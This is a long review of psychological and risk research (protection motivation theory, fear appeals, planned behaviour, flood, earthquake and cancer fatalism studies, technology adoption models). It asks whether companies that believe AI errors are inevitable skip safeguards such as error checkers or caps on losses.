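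1. In the threat appraisal, a person considers how bad the harm would be, how likely she is to suffer it, and what she gains by carrying on as before.
2. In the coping appraisal, she considers whether a protective measure would work (response efficacy), whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy), and what it would cost her.
3. A serious threat and a promising remedy motivate her to protect herself. The rewards of carrying on and the cost of the remedy reduce that motivation.

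In the 1975 version, Rogers multiplied the severity of the harm, its probability and the efficacy of the response. A manager who thinks no measure works would then have no motivation to adopt one, however serious the threat. The decision rule gives the same result, because the expected saving is zero if *e* is zero.

But people may add their ratings of the threat and the remedy instead of multiplying them. In *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, Rogers (1985) told 89 students about an imaginary danger and varied how harmful and probable it was and how well the remedy worked. A sum of these factors fitted the students' intentions to use the remedy much better than a product did. Suppose a manager rates the threat from AI errors at 9 out of 10 and the checker's effectiveness at 0. Multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 9, so a manager who adds may buy the checker even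 though she thinks it is useless. That would waste money if the checker is useless, but would protect the company if she has underestimated it.

The theory therefore predicts that a deployer who sees a serious threat and no effective response will be less inclined to adopt a safeguard, but it doesn't predict whether that inclination will disappear entirely.

Newcastle University also describes a later extension by Oakley and colleagues (2020), which adds a step between the two appraisals. In this step, people decide whether protection is their responsibility before they consider how to cope. This fits the translation engineer who expected the next engineer to deal with bias. He may never have considered whether a check would work. The extension is new, and researchers have not yet established how widely it applies.

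Some researchers treat fatalism as a result of a poor coping appraisal. *Protection Motivation Theory and Adolescents' Perceptions of Exercise* describes an experiment that varied information about whether exercise prevents heart disease, how much a regular programme costs people, and whether they could keep it up. The researchers measured four unhelpful ways of coping: fatalism, avoidance, wishful thinking and hopelessness. If companies work the same way, a manager may call AI errors inevitable because she has already found the remedy too expensive, and convincing her that errors are avoidable would not reduce the expense.

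### Witte: managing the danger or the fear

Frightening messages sometimes backfire. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed the extended parallel process model to explain why, and introduced it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, sets out how people respond to such a message:

1. They judge the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they ignore the message.
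2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything about it.
3. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, for instance by using sunscreen to prevent skin cancer.
4. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny the threat or decide that someone is manipulating them.

People respond more strongly when they perceive a greater threat, but their belief in the remedy determines whether they take more care or give up. The "critical point" is where the perceived threat begins to outweigh that belief. Someone with moderate faith in a safeguard takes more care as the threat grows, until the threat suddenly seems insurmountable and she gives up.

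One report of a mistaken refund might therefore prompt the manager to install a checker, while many reports of ruinous losses might make her stop reading them. If she doesn't believe any remedy would work, she passes the critical point as soon as she takes the threat seriously. Witte's model predicts that she will then protect herself from worry and leave the chatbot as it is. The leader of the deepfake project may be an example. He tried not to read the parts of crash logs that revealed pornography, although he also had a practical reason to keep using the logs.

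Rogers and Witte thus disagree about warnings that offer no remedy. If people add threat and efficacy together, a more frightening warning always helps a little. According to Witte, such a warning produces more denial in people who think they can do nothing.

A belief that nobody can control AI errors could make the errors seem more threatening and safeguards seem less useful. In his research on risk perception, Paul Slovic counted lack of control as part of dread, which Witte likens to perceived threat, though she says the match is imperfect. If the effects of these two changes on protection were simply added, they would partly cancel out, but in Witte's model both push the manager towards managing her fear.

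It is not always clear which responses count as managing fear. Witte includes angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor. But neighbours can't repair the reactor, and protesting may be their best way to make it safer. Likewise, a manager who refuses to use a chatbot may be avoiding a subject that worries her, or she may be taking the surest precaution available.

Witte also cites a French opinion poll taken after the Chernobyl disaster. Of people living near two nuclear power stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened. She uses the poll to argue that officials should tell people what to do and not merely reassure them. The poll also suggests that people who can't prevent an accident may still be interested in limiting the harm, although wanting information is much easier than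 acting on it.

People who believe a remedy works may still not use it if they think they are in little danger. Witte's example is radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer. Testing a home for it was simple and cheap, but most Americans did little because they underestimated the danger and thought their own homes were safer than average. Many of the companies that were confident about their AI agents' access but did not limit it may likewise have underestimated the danger, and so never considered whether limits would work.

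### Ajzen: feeling able to act

In *Theory of planned behavior*, Ajzen (1991) names three influences on a person's intention to do something: her attitude (whether she thinks doing it would be good or bad), the social pressure she perceives, and her perceived behavioural control (how easy or difficult it seems to her). Perceived control also affects whether she follows through. Of two people equally determined to learn to ski, the one who is confident of succeeding is more likely to persevere.

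Control in this theory means control over an action, not over its results. If the manager could easily install the checker but thinks it is useless, her perceived behavioural control is high but her attitude towards installing it is unfavourable. If she thinks it would work but has no engineer to install it, her attitude is favourable but her perceived control is low. The theory predicts a weak intention in both cases, but evidence that the checker works would strengthen it in the first, and access to an engineer would strengthen it in the second. The threat affects her intention only if it changes one of the theory's three influences, for instance by making the checker seem more worthwhile.

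Ajzen says researchers must measure control over the exact behaviour they want to predict. To predict donations to the Red Cross, for example, they should ask about donating to the Red Cross, not about donating in general. Asking executives whether they fully control their AI systems is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will install a particular check.

People who feel little control may respond more strongly to social pressure. La Barbera and Ajzen (2020), in *Control Interactions in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, asked 402 people in Italy about voting for closer European integration. Among those whose perceived control was well below average, each extra point of social pressure on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.40-point stronger intention to vote that way, compared with 0.03 points among those well above average. A survey of 282 people about food waste found similar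 figures, 0.38 and 0.08.

In the voting study, people's own attitudes also predicted their intentions less strongly when they felt little control, but this wasn't true in the food waste study. These effects are modest and come from questionnaires about intentions, and they don't show that low control makes people conform. If the pattern carries over to AI, a manager who feels helpless would do whatever others seem to expect. She might install a check she doubts because her customers and industry expect one, or run an unprotected chatbot because all her competitors do.

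### Three possible responses

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. A deployer who has given up on making errors less likely can still make the consequences smaller or stay away from the risk. That leaves three possible responses:

- **Do nothing.** The company runs the chatbot without safeguards because none seems worth having.
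- **Limit the damage.** It leaves out the checker but caps refunds or has staff approve large payments.
- **Do not deploy.** It rejects the chatbot, switches it off, or keeps it away from tasks where errors are expensive.

In its guidance on responding to AI risks, NIST calls these accepting, mitigating and avoiding a risk. It also lists transferring a risk, for example through insurance. Transferring the risk limits the deployer's loss but may do nothing for the customers.

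Believing that errors can't be reduced can lead a manager to switch a chatbot off or to run it without protection, depending on how much money it saves. Suppose it saves the company $30,000 a month in staff costs. If she sees no way to reduce the $40,000 loss from errors, she should switch it off on financial grounds. If she believes the $8,000 checker would halve the loss, she should keep the chatbot and add the checker, because the company still comes out $2,000 ahead. But if the chatbot saves $60,000 a month, the company gains $20,000 even without protection, so a manager who thinks the errors can't be reduced has a financial reason to keep it running.

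A cap on losses changes both cases. If it limits the loss to $10,000, a chatbot that saves $30,000 is worth keeping as long as the cap costs less than $20,000. A manager who believes the cap works has no financial reason to switch the chatbot off just because she doubts the checker.

Of the three responses, Ehrlich and Yin's model suggests that people would limit the damage, while Witte's suggests that they would do nothing and avoid thinking about the errors. Rogers and Ajzen explain why someone might reject a particular safeguard, but say little about what she would do instead.

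### How to tell the responses apart

Researchers would have to compare fatalists with deployers that face similar losses and costs but believe in safeguards. Each response should leave a different pattern:

| Response of the fatalists | Measures that prevent or catch errors | Limits on damage | Use of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Fewer | No more than other deployers | About the same |
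| Limit the damage | Fewer | More, or stricter | About the same |
| Do not deploy | Few, because there is little to protect | Few, for the same reason | Less, or only for low-stakes tasks |

Counting safeguards would miss a switch from catching errors to limiting their damage, because a company that replaces an error checker with a cap on damage still has one safeguard. A survey of companies that use AI would miss those that decided against it. If many fatalists avoid AI, the fatalists left in the survey will be those who find it very useful or don't worry much about errors, and fatalism will seem to make companies more reckless than it does.

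The most the manager would pay for the checker also indicates how effective she thinks it is. If she would pay up to $4,000 a month to reduce a loss of $40,000, she thinks the checker would prevent about 10% of that loss. A complete fatalist would pay nothing. An indifferent manager might also offer very little, so researchers would also have to ask how much she thinks the errors cost her company.

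Fatalism and missing safeguards could be correlated even if fatalism doesn't cause companies to omit safeguards. A wealthy company can afford more safeguards and may also feel more in control. A company that has installed a good checker will have learned from experience that checkers work, so the safeguard may have produced the belief that errors can be controlled.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show a random half of a group of deployers an honest demonstration of a checker, offer the checker to everyone at the same price, and record for six months what they bought, what they capped and what they switched off. If disbelief had held deployers back, those who saw the demonstration should buy more checkers. If some had been relying on caps instead, they might loosen those caps. Showing some deployers alarming incidents without any remedy would test Witte's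 model against one that simply adds threat and efficacy.

### Where companies differ from individuals

All three psychological theories describe individuals. Naskar and Lindahl, who review research on Ajzen's theory, describe it as a theory of individual decisions. Managers have fears to cope with, but a company itself does not, and its procedures may keep incident reports coming even when everyone would rather stop reading them.

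When departments have separate budgets, the one that pays for a safeguard may not be the one that benefits. Suppose the IT department would pay $8,000 for the checker, while the customer service department would save $20,000 in refunds. The head of IT may turn it down even if she is sure it works. And if the company has only $8,000 to spend, it may pass over a checker that meets the decision rule and fund a project with a higher return.

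A committee's voting rule can magnify or reduce the effect of its members' fatalism. Suppose each of five managers independently has a 20% chance of being a fatalist, and that fatalists always vote against a safeguard while the others vote for it. If approval must be unanimous, the committee rejects the safeguard about 67% of the time. If a majority is enough, it rejects it about 6% of the time. The managers' beliefs are the same on average in both cases, so predicting a committee's decision from a survey of managers would also require knowing the voting rule.

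The figures a committee sees may also come from someone who has already decided. ENISA warns that people can easily manipulate such calculations to justify a decision, and reprints an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier. An incident that would cost $20 million, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, justifies spending up to $2,000 a year to prevent it. If the chief financial officer thinks it would cost only $10 million, the justified spending halves, and nobody can prove him wrong. A low estimate of a checker's effectiveness in a business case is therefore weak evidence that anyone believes the estimate.

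Liability matters because *L* is the loss to the company, which may be much smaller than the loss to its customers. If the company bears only $50 of each $400 loss, the 100 costly errors cost it $5,000 a month, and even a perfect checker isn't worth $8,000. The manager who turns it down may say that AI errors are inevitable, but the price alone explains her decision. If a court then makes the company pay the full $400, a checker that she still expects to prevent 25% of the loss becomes worth buying.

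## What happens with other risks when people think nothing can be done?

People who think nothing can be done about earthquakes, floods or cancer tend to take fewer precautions, but the link is usually modest and sometimes absent. Experiments suggest the belief is part of the cause, because people who come to think a remedy works become more willing to use it and somewhat more likely to do so. Frightening warnings generally achieve less if they offer no remedy, but there is little evidence that they make people more careless. Nearly all of this research is about people protecting themselves, whereas AI errors often harm people other than the deployer.

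### Why some buildings stay up

Builders can prevent much of the damage from an earthquake, even though nobody can prevent the earthquake itself. Hurnen and McClure (1997), in *The Effect of Increased Earthquake Knowledge on Perceived Preventability of Earthquake Damage*, suggest that people confuse the two and assume that the damage is just as uncontrollable. The furniture manager makes a similar mistake if she concludes that AI errors can't be reduced because they can't be eliminated.

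John McClure, a psychologist at Victoria University of Wellington, and his colleagues studied what encourages this mistake by describing earthquake damage to people in different ways and asking how preventable it was. According to NZSM Online, people thought damage was more preventable, and blamed building design more, when it was described as exceptional rather than general. *The effects of media descriptions on judgements about earthquakes* reports a similar result from an experiment with 160 students. Those who read about general destruction gave more fatalistic answers than those who read that only certain buildings were damaged.

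McClure, Sutton and Wilson (2007) based their scenarios on real reports from the earthquakes in Kobe, Japan, and Northridge, California. People rated the damage as more preventable when the scenario mentioned the poor design of the damaged buildings.

If one building falls and its neighbour stands, something besides the earthquake must have made a difference. This is harder to see in a report that a whole district collapsed, even if every building in it had the same weakness. Some people can still work it out. In an earlier study that Hurnen and McClure describe, people who could name more causes of earthquake damage saw widespread destruction as more preventable. The two groups did not differ when damage was the exception.

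These experiments show that a news report can make people more or less fatalistic about damage, but they measured only judgements, so they don't show whether a report changes what people do.

Hurnen and McClure did ask about preparation. They gave residents of a Wellington suburb 15 questions about preventing earthquake damage, then went through the answers with each person and explained the correct ones. Before and after, 96 people rated how likely it was that something could have prevented the damage and deaths in earthquakes like Kobe's. The average rose from 3.4 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, and some people may have said what they thought the researcher wanted to hear, but one conversation seems to have made the residents less fatalistic.

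However, people who thought damage was preventable were no better prepared at home. Before the session, the correlation between this belief and preparation was −0.05 on one question and −0.11 on another. A study of about 100 people could easily miss a weak link, but probably not a strong one. Knowledge about preventing damage was weakly correlated with preparation (0.21).

The belief may have had too little to do with the behaviour. Preventing the destruction in Kobe would have depended largely on engineers, while the checklist covered what people had done for themselves. Hurnen and McClure think many residents saw preparation as the government's responsibility. Such people may be confident that earthquake damage is preventable and still do nothing about it.

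Comparing cities also doesn't show whether fatalism makes people prepare less. *Are two earthquakes better than one* covers three New Zealand cities after a series of earthquakes near Cook Strait. People in Wellington and Christchurch were less fatalistic and had prepared more than people in Palmerston North. But Palmerston North was also far from those earthquakes and from an earlier series near Christchurch, so the difference in preparation may have come from experience rather than fatalism.

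### Flood precautions

Flood researchers have more often recorded what households did. *A Review of Risk Perceptions and Other Factors* (Bubeck, Botzen and Aerts, 2012) found little evidence of the expected link between seeing a high risk and taking precautions. *Assessment of upstream flood risk in the Rhine Basin* (Bubeck, te Linde and Aerts, 2013) gives the figures behind that review, from 16 studies of about 12,000 people in seven countries. In a Texas study, for example, people's estimates of the likelihood of a flood explained only 1% of the variation in their protective behaviour.

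Beliefs about coping were more consistently related to precautions. One of the studies, Grothmann and Reusswig's survey of 157 people in Germany, measured several influences in the same sample, so they can be compared. The ranges below cover four precautions.

| Factor | Correlation with taking precautions |
|---|---|
| Fatalism, hopelessness or wishful thinking | −0.41 to −0.28 |
| Belief that one can cope | −0.02 to 0.38 |
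| Perceived risk | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Earlier experience of floods | 0.28 to 0.34 |
| Income | 0.11 to 0.36 |
| Owning one's home | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If half of all households were fatalistic and half had taken a certain precaution, a correlation of −0.28 would mean that 36% of the fatalistic households had taken it, compared with 64% of the others. At −0.41, the figures would be about 30% and 70%. That is a large difference, but income and home ownership correlated about as strongly with some precautions.

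The first row of the table also includes wishful thinking as well as fatalism. A wishful thinker expects no flood, and so is more like the overconfident manager than the fatalistic one.

In a survey of 752 households along the German Rhine, Bubeck and colleagues separated the belief that a precaution works (response efficacy) from the belief that one can carry it out (self-efficacy). Both beliefs helped to explain who had taken precautions, which ranged from structural changes to insurance, as did whether friends and neighbours had taken them. Many people approved of a precaution but kept putting it off, so even a firm belief that a precaution works may not be enough to make people act.

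Research on other climate hazards has found similar results. *Addressing the climate change adaptation puzzle*, which draws on meta-analyses (studies that pool many studies' results), concludes that people's beliefs about protective actions are the strongest predictors of what they do. In pooled results from 106 studies in 23 countries, both efficacy beliefs were among the strongest correlates of protective behaviour, along with negative feelings and what other people do. Knowledge and experience of the hazard had weaker links.

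All these results are correlations. They agree well enough to make a causal effect plausible, but they can't show how large it is.

### Cancer, and three kinds of pessimism

*Fatalistic Beliefs about Cancer Prevention and Three Prevention Behaviors* (Niederdeppe and Levy, 2007) analysed responses to three statements in a 2003 telephone survey of 6,369 American adults about their beliefs and habits. It found that 27.0% agreed that people can do little to lower their chances of getting cancer, 47.1% that almost everything seems to cause it, and 71.5% that there is so much advice that it's hard to know what to follow.

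Only the first belief is clearly fatalistic, though Niederdeppe and Levy used the term for all three. Someone who finds the advice confusing may be willing to follow it once it becomes clear.

People who held these beliefs were less likely to exercise weekly or eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day, and more likely to smoke, even after Niederdeppe and Levy allowed for social and demographic differences. HealthDay's *Many Americans Confused About Cancer* linked smoking in particular to the belief that it's hard to know what to do, so confusion may explain some of what looks like the effect of fatalism. A manager who has heard conflicting advice from software vendors might likewise leave her chatbot unprotected without believing that protection is impossible.

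*Relationship Between Fatalistic Cancer Beliefs and Risky Health Behaviors* found that, among adults who had never had cancer, each extra point on a fatalism scale was associated with 30% higher odds of riskier behaviour. About 43% of the sample had at least one risky habit, and 30% higher odds would make that about 50%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 62% higher odds.

The link with cancer screening is less consistent. Most earlier studies found no significant relationship between fatalism and colorectal cancer screening after allowing for other differences, according to *The role of sex and rurality in cancer fatalistic beliefs*. One exception was a study in rural Kentucky, where people who thought they could do nothing to reduce their risk were less likely to get an endoscopy. *Beliefs associated with cancer screening behaviors*, a study of African Americans and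 African immigrants, found less cervical screening among fatalists, but no link between fatalism and breast or colorectal screening.

This may be partly because screening largely serves to find cancer early. Someone who thinks cancer is unavoidable still has a reason to want that, just as the furniture manager has a reason to cap refunds even if she can't stop the chatbot's mistakes. Someone who thinks cancer is always fatal has no such reason. *Beliefs about the effects of health behaviors on cancer risk* describes cancer fatalism as including both beliefs, along with confusion about the advice. A questionnaire that mixes them could miss two opposite effects. A survey of companies would have the same problem if it covered whether AI errors were "inevitable" but not whether the damage was.

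### When researchers change the beliefs

By trying to change a belief in a random half of their participants, experimenters can separate its effect from the effects of other differences between people who hold it and people who don't, which surveys can't do.

Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, pooled experiments that had made people take a risk more seriously. On average, people's intentions to protect themselves rose by 0.31 standard deviations and their protective behaviour by 0.23. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another.

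The effects were much larger when experiments also increased people's belief that the remedy worked and that they could carry it out. Intentions then rose by 0.98 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.45. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means the average person in the treated group did more than about 67% of the control group, compared with 59% for an effect of 0.23.

This is stronger evidence than the surveys provide that efficacy beliefs affect what people do. But the gap between 0.23 and 0.45 comes largely from comparing different experiments, and the experiments that raised all the beliefs may have used better materials or easier precautions. There were also few of them, and *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) lists only seven comparisons behind the largest effect.

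Sheeran and colleagues also excluded experiments that failed to make people take the risk more seriously. Their results therefore show what tends to happen after beliefs change, not how often attempts to change them succeed. Even when beliefs did change, intentions changed about twice as much as behaviour, so a manager who is convinced by a demonstration and decides to buy a checker may still not buy one.

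Floyd and colleagues and Milne and colleagues each published a meta-analysis of research on Rogers's protection motivation theory in 2000, and Bubeck and colleagues drew on both to define coping. Bigsby and Albarracín list the Floyd meta-analysis among the reviews that found positive overall effects of frightening messages, ranging from 0.08 to 0.52. The later experimental reviews are more useful for identifying causes.

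### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

Witte's model predicts that a frightening message will make people avoid or deny the danger if they see no way to deal with it. Researchers still disagree about whether this happens.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) includes only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the response, in every combination, and then measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed people's behaviour only when efficacy was high.

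*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered a much wider range of studies, with 27,372 participants in 248 samples. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The results supported the prediction that these messages do less good when they don't mention an effective remedy, but not the prediction that such messages do harm. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

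Both reviews found that a warning is more effective when it comes with a remedy. They reach different conclusions about warnings without one, and neither has the evidence to fully answer the question. The smaller review covers six experiments, which are too few to show whether such warnings have no effect or do slight harm. The larger review has plenty of data, but much of it concerns attitudes and intentions rather than behavior, and an average can hide a minority of people who gave up.

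A message that doesn't mention a remedy is a poor test of fatalism because people may already know one, as smokers know they could quit. Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, which covered 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, therefore distinguished messages that left out the remedy from messages that cast doubt on it. In some experiments of the second kind, participants read that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer.

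Frightening messages had more influence when they said that the remedy worked. Casting doubt on the remedy made no detectable difference to their influence. This fits poorly with Witte's model, in which people should be most inclined to give up when they doubt the remedy. Perhaps many participants didn't believe what they read, or had tried the remedy and trusted their own experience.

Telling people that they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference either. Sheeran and colleagues did find large effects, but in experiments where people had actually become more confident. Bigsby and Albarracín looked at what the messages contained, whether or not they convinced anyone, so their result may mean that reassurance is a poor way to make people confident.

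Bigsby and Albarracín don't independently confirm Tannenbaum and colleagues' findings, because Albarracín worked on both reviews and their review reuses 54% of the earlier one's sample.

Evidence about actual behaviour is still scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most of them from 2020 or later, and only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the dispute continued when a later article by Kok and colleagues, who thought such messages work only in very rare cases, drew many replies.

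On balance, the evidence favours the modest claim that frightening warnings work better when they also offer a remedy. It gives little support to the idea that stories about AI disasters will by themselves make companies give up on safeguards.

### Do precautions create the belief?

Installing a flood barrier may make a household feel more in control, which would explain some of the correlation between perceived control and protection. It may also make the household see less risk, which would help explain why people who worry about floods don't seem much better protected.

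Testing whether taking precautions changes people's beliefs requires questioning the same people repeatedly. In *Flood adaptation*, Luu, Thieken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 401 people in Vietnam three times over a year and a half, and 94% stayed in the study. Taking precautions did not noticeably reduce how much risk people perceived. It also didn't change how well they thought they could cope, except that people felt more able to afford retrofitting their homes after they had done it.

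The sample was large enough that Luu and colleagues would probably have noticed a medium or strong effect, though not a weak one. So the precautions do not seem to have created much of the sense of control, at least in this group.

Fatalism did predict later beliefs. Fatalists came to see floods as more likely and more serious, and themselves as less able to cope. Wishful thinkers came to see floods as less likely and felt more able to cope. This is another reason not to combine the two groups, which the German flood study did. The findings also suggest that fatalism may reinforce itself, although following people over time doesn't rule out some other cause, such as a run of bad luck that made them both fatalistic and less able to cope.

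Precautions may affect beliefs more in companies that use AI than in households at risk of flooding, because the companies can see sooner whether the precautions work. A household can own a flood barrier for years before a flood tests it, but a shop that installs an error checker can see on the first day how many of the AI's made-up policies it catches.

### Do fatalists have fewer options?

Fatalism may also reflect a lack of money or choices. *Beliefs about the effects of health behaviors on cancer risk* notes that cancer fatalism varies with education and income, and that poorer Americans have less access to healthy food and medical care. Someone who can't afford a doctor may be right to think there is little she can do. Her circumstances could then explain both her fatalism and her behavior.

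A made-up example shows how comparing fatalists with other people can mislead. Suppose 500 households can easily afford a flood barrier and 500 can barely afford one. In the richer group, 20% are fatalists and 40% buy a barrier. In the poorer group, 60% are fatalists and 10% buy one. Within each group, fatalists are as likely to buy as everyone else. But across both groups, 70 of the 400 fatalists buy a barrier (17.5%), compared with 180 of the other 600 households (30%). Fatalism appears to cut purchases by more than a third, although it has no effect in this example.

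The correlation in this example is about −0.14, half the size of the weakest correlation for fatalism in the German flood study. Differences in wealth would have to be more extreme than in this example to explain that result completely, but they could explain a good part of it.

Researchers can compare people with similar incomes, which is what Niederdeppe and Levy's adjustment for social and demographic differences is meant to do. This helps, but people on the same income can have very different options. A tenant can't rebuild her landlord's ground floor, and a shift worker may find it hard to exercise regularly. Adjustment can also remove part of the real effect of fatalism if poverty makes people fatalistic and fatalism then stops them from acting.

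For deployers, the equivalent of income would include the budget for safeguards, access to engineers and the supplier's cooperation. Company size is only a rough guide to these. The furniture shop's part-time web developer may have more freedom to change its chatbot than a bank's engineer who needs five approvals.

### From households to companies

The earthquake research probably applies best to AI errors. People can't remove the cause of either problem, but they can reduce the damage, and general accounts of either hide the difference between those who took precautions and those who didn't. It is also plausible that managers, like householders, pay more attention to whether a particular measure works than to how alarming the risk is, and that they notice what others around them do.

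A shop can avoid chatbot errors altogether by not using a chatbot, but households have fewer ways to avoid earthquakes. The nearest equivalent is not buying a house in a dangerous place. Hurnen and McClure cite a study in which telling buyers about earthquake and flood hazards had no effect on which homes they chose. The parallel isn't close, since a shop can drop a chatbot far more easily than a family can move, so fatalistic deployers may avoid the risk more often than fatalistic householders do.

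The most important difference between these risks and AI errors is who gets hurt. A householder who gives up on flood protection risks damage to her own home, and someone who ignores advice about cancer mostly endangers herself. When a deployer's AI makes errors, its customers may bear most of the harm, and they have no say in its safeguards. The deployer may not hear about the harm, in which case its fatalism goes unchallenged.

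Floods offer one example of precautions that protect other people. After the Rhine flooded in 1993, many households and businesses replaced their oil heating or secured their oil tanks. When it flooded again in 1995, Cologne had 6 oil spills, down from 100. Bubeck and colleagues report that even households that had taken no precautions benefited, because the water was less contaminated. But an oil spill also ruins the house it starts in, so the owners had good reason to secure their tanks for their own sake.

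A householder has a reason to buy protection if she thinks it works, but a company that deploys AI may not. If the company pays for its own errors, its decision to buy a checker can depend on whether it thinks the checker works. If its customers bear most of the loss and it cares only about money, it may turn down even a perfect checker, and fatalism then makes no difference. Studies of self-protection are therefore a better guide to companies that pay for their own errors, and probably overstate the effect of fatalism at companies whose customers pay. A manager who cares about customers' losses even when they cost the company nothing is more like the householder, because she too has a reason to buy a checker if she thinks it works.

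## What do technology and security adoption studies say about perceived control?

People are more likely to adopt a technology if they feel able to use it, but whether they think it is useful usually matters more. Fatalists doubt that safeguards are useful. In information security, people's belief that a measure works and that they can carry it out predicts their precautions better than how threatened they feel. However, many of these studies rely on questionnaires, and people often don't do what they intend. Feeling in control of an AI system can also make people use it more without making its errors rarer.

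### Where control enters the models

The technology acceptance model is the simplest common theory of why people adopt a technology. In this model, people's use of a system depends on their attitude towards it, which depends on how useful and easy to use they think it is (Mayer, Kunz and Volkamer, 2017, *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security Context*). The model has no separate factor for perceived control. Ease of use comes closest, since someone who finds a program easy to use probably also feels able to run it.

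The later unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT) combines several earlier theories. Newcastle University's guide, *Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology*, lists among them Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which includes the idea of perceived behavioural control. Three of UTAUT's four main influences shape what people intend to do. The fourth, "facilitating conditions", is the belief that one has the organisational and technical support to use the technology, and it affects use directly. If the furniture manager wants a program that checks her chatbot's replies but thinks her website can't run it, the facilitating conditions are poor.

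Blut, Chong and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, pooled results from 737,112 users in 1,935 samples.

| Influence | What the person believes | Correlation with intention | Correlation with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | It will help me | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Effort expectancy | It is easy to use | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | 0.43 | 0.32 |
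| Facilitating conditions | I have the support to use it | 0.39 | 0.37 |

On its own, expected usefulness accounts for about 21% of the variation in use, facilitating conditions (support) for 14% and social influence for 10%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. Of the four factors, only support is linked about as closely to use as to intention, which fits the idea that it matters most once people try to act.

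The correlations vary widely around their averages. Blut and colleagues' results imply that in most settings the true correlation between facilitating conditions and use lies somewhere between 0.11 and 0.63. The correlations also don't show whether the sense of support or the use came first. Someone who uses a program every day learns whom to ask for help, so use may create part of the sense of support.

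UTAUT describes individuals' decisions and has no term for regulation. To study firms, researchers often use the technology-organisation-environment framework, which Louis Tornatzky and Mitchell Fleischer introduced in 1990. It divides the influences on a firm's decision into those from the technology, those from the firm (its size, money and skills) and those from outside, such as competitors and regulators. Perceived control enters mainly through managers' views of what their firm has the means to do.

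The framework sorts influences but doesn't explain how much each one matters, and two studies that use it may measure different things. Researchers could use it to study why some firms adopt rules and checks for AI, but the usual questions about budgets and skills would only detect a belief that the firm lacks the means to adopt them. A well-funded bank whose managers think that no check works would still appear ready to adopt one. Researchers would also have to ask whether managers think the checks work to detect this kind of fatalism.

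### A chatbot and its safeguard

Perceived control has nearly opposite implications for safety depending on whether people feel able to use a chatbot or a safeguard. A manager who is confident that she can run a chatbot is more likely to get one, and so to have chatbot errors, while a manager who is confident that she can run an error checker is more likely to have fewer of them. We therefore can't infer anything about safety from a correlation between perceived control and "AI adoption" without knowing what people adopted.

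Usefulness also means something different for a safeguard. The chatbot is useful if it answers customers cheaply, while the checker is useful if it catches invented policies. Performance expectancy (expected usefulness) therefore overlaps with response efficacy, and facilitating conditions overlap with self-efficacy. Looking for fatalism only under facilitating conditions could make it seem a minor influence, but the belief that nothing works would lower performance expectancy, the strongest of the four predictors.

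Perceived usefulness overlaps only partly with response efficacy, the belief that a protective measure works. Mayer and colleagues reviewed studies of people's intentions to behave securely, such as by checking links before clicking on them. They classed the effects of perceived usefulness and attitude as medium, and those of response efficacy, self-efficacy and perceived behavioural control as weak. Usefulness evidently covers more than whether a tool stops attacks, and may include whether it gets in the way of work.

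Part of the difference may be statistical. The review used path coefficients, which measure the strength of a link after allowing for the other influences in the same model. An influence tends to have a larger coefficient when the model includes one other influence than when it includes four, so coefficients from small and large models are hard to compare.

Mayer and colleagues also counted only statistically significant results. If 20 teams study an influence that has no effect, about one of them will get a significant result by chance, and a review like this would include that result and leave out the other 19. The finding that 11 of 14 influences had reliable effects is therefore probably an overestimate.

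The review also allows a rough comparison with enforcement. Employees' beliefs about how likely and how severe punishment would be had weak effects on their intentions, comparable to the effect of self-efficacy, though few studies had tested this. An employee's worry about a reprimand differs from a company's worry about a fine, so this is limited evidence about regulation.

### Efficacy and threat in information security

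Information security is the closest well-studied parallel to AI errors. Nobody can eliminate malicious software or guarantee that a disk won't fail, but updates, virus scanners and backups reduce the damage. Many researchers in the field have used Rogers's protection motivation theory.

Mou, Cohen and colleagues (2022) pooled 92 studies in *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* and found that response efficacy and self-efficacy had the largest average effects on security behaviour. The severity of the threat also predicted people's intentions, but the evidence on its likelihood was mixed. Lowry, Moody and colleagues (2023) analysed 383 studies in *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management*, using a method meant to avoid statistical flaws in similar earlier work. They also found that efficacy predicted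 the motivation to protect oneself better than threat did. The two reviews must share many studies, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation. But the ranking was the same under a different method, and it matches the research on floods.

Neither review found that the cost of a precaution made much difference. That would be surprising if it were true of companies, since a manager has reason not to buy a checker that costs more than she expects it to save. Lowry and colleagues limit their conclusion to costs "as currently measured". We may not learn much about a purchase that needs its own budget from questions about the nuisance of a longer password.

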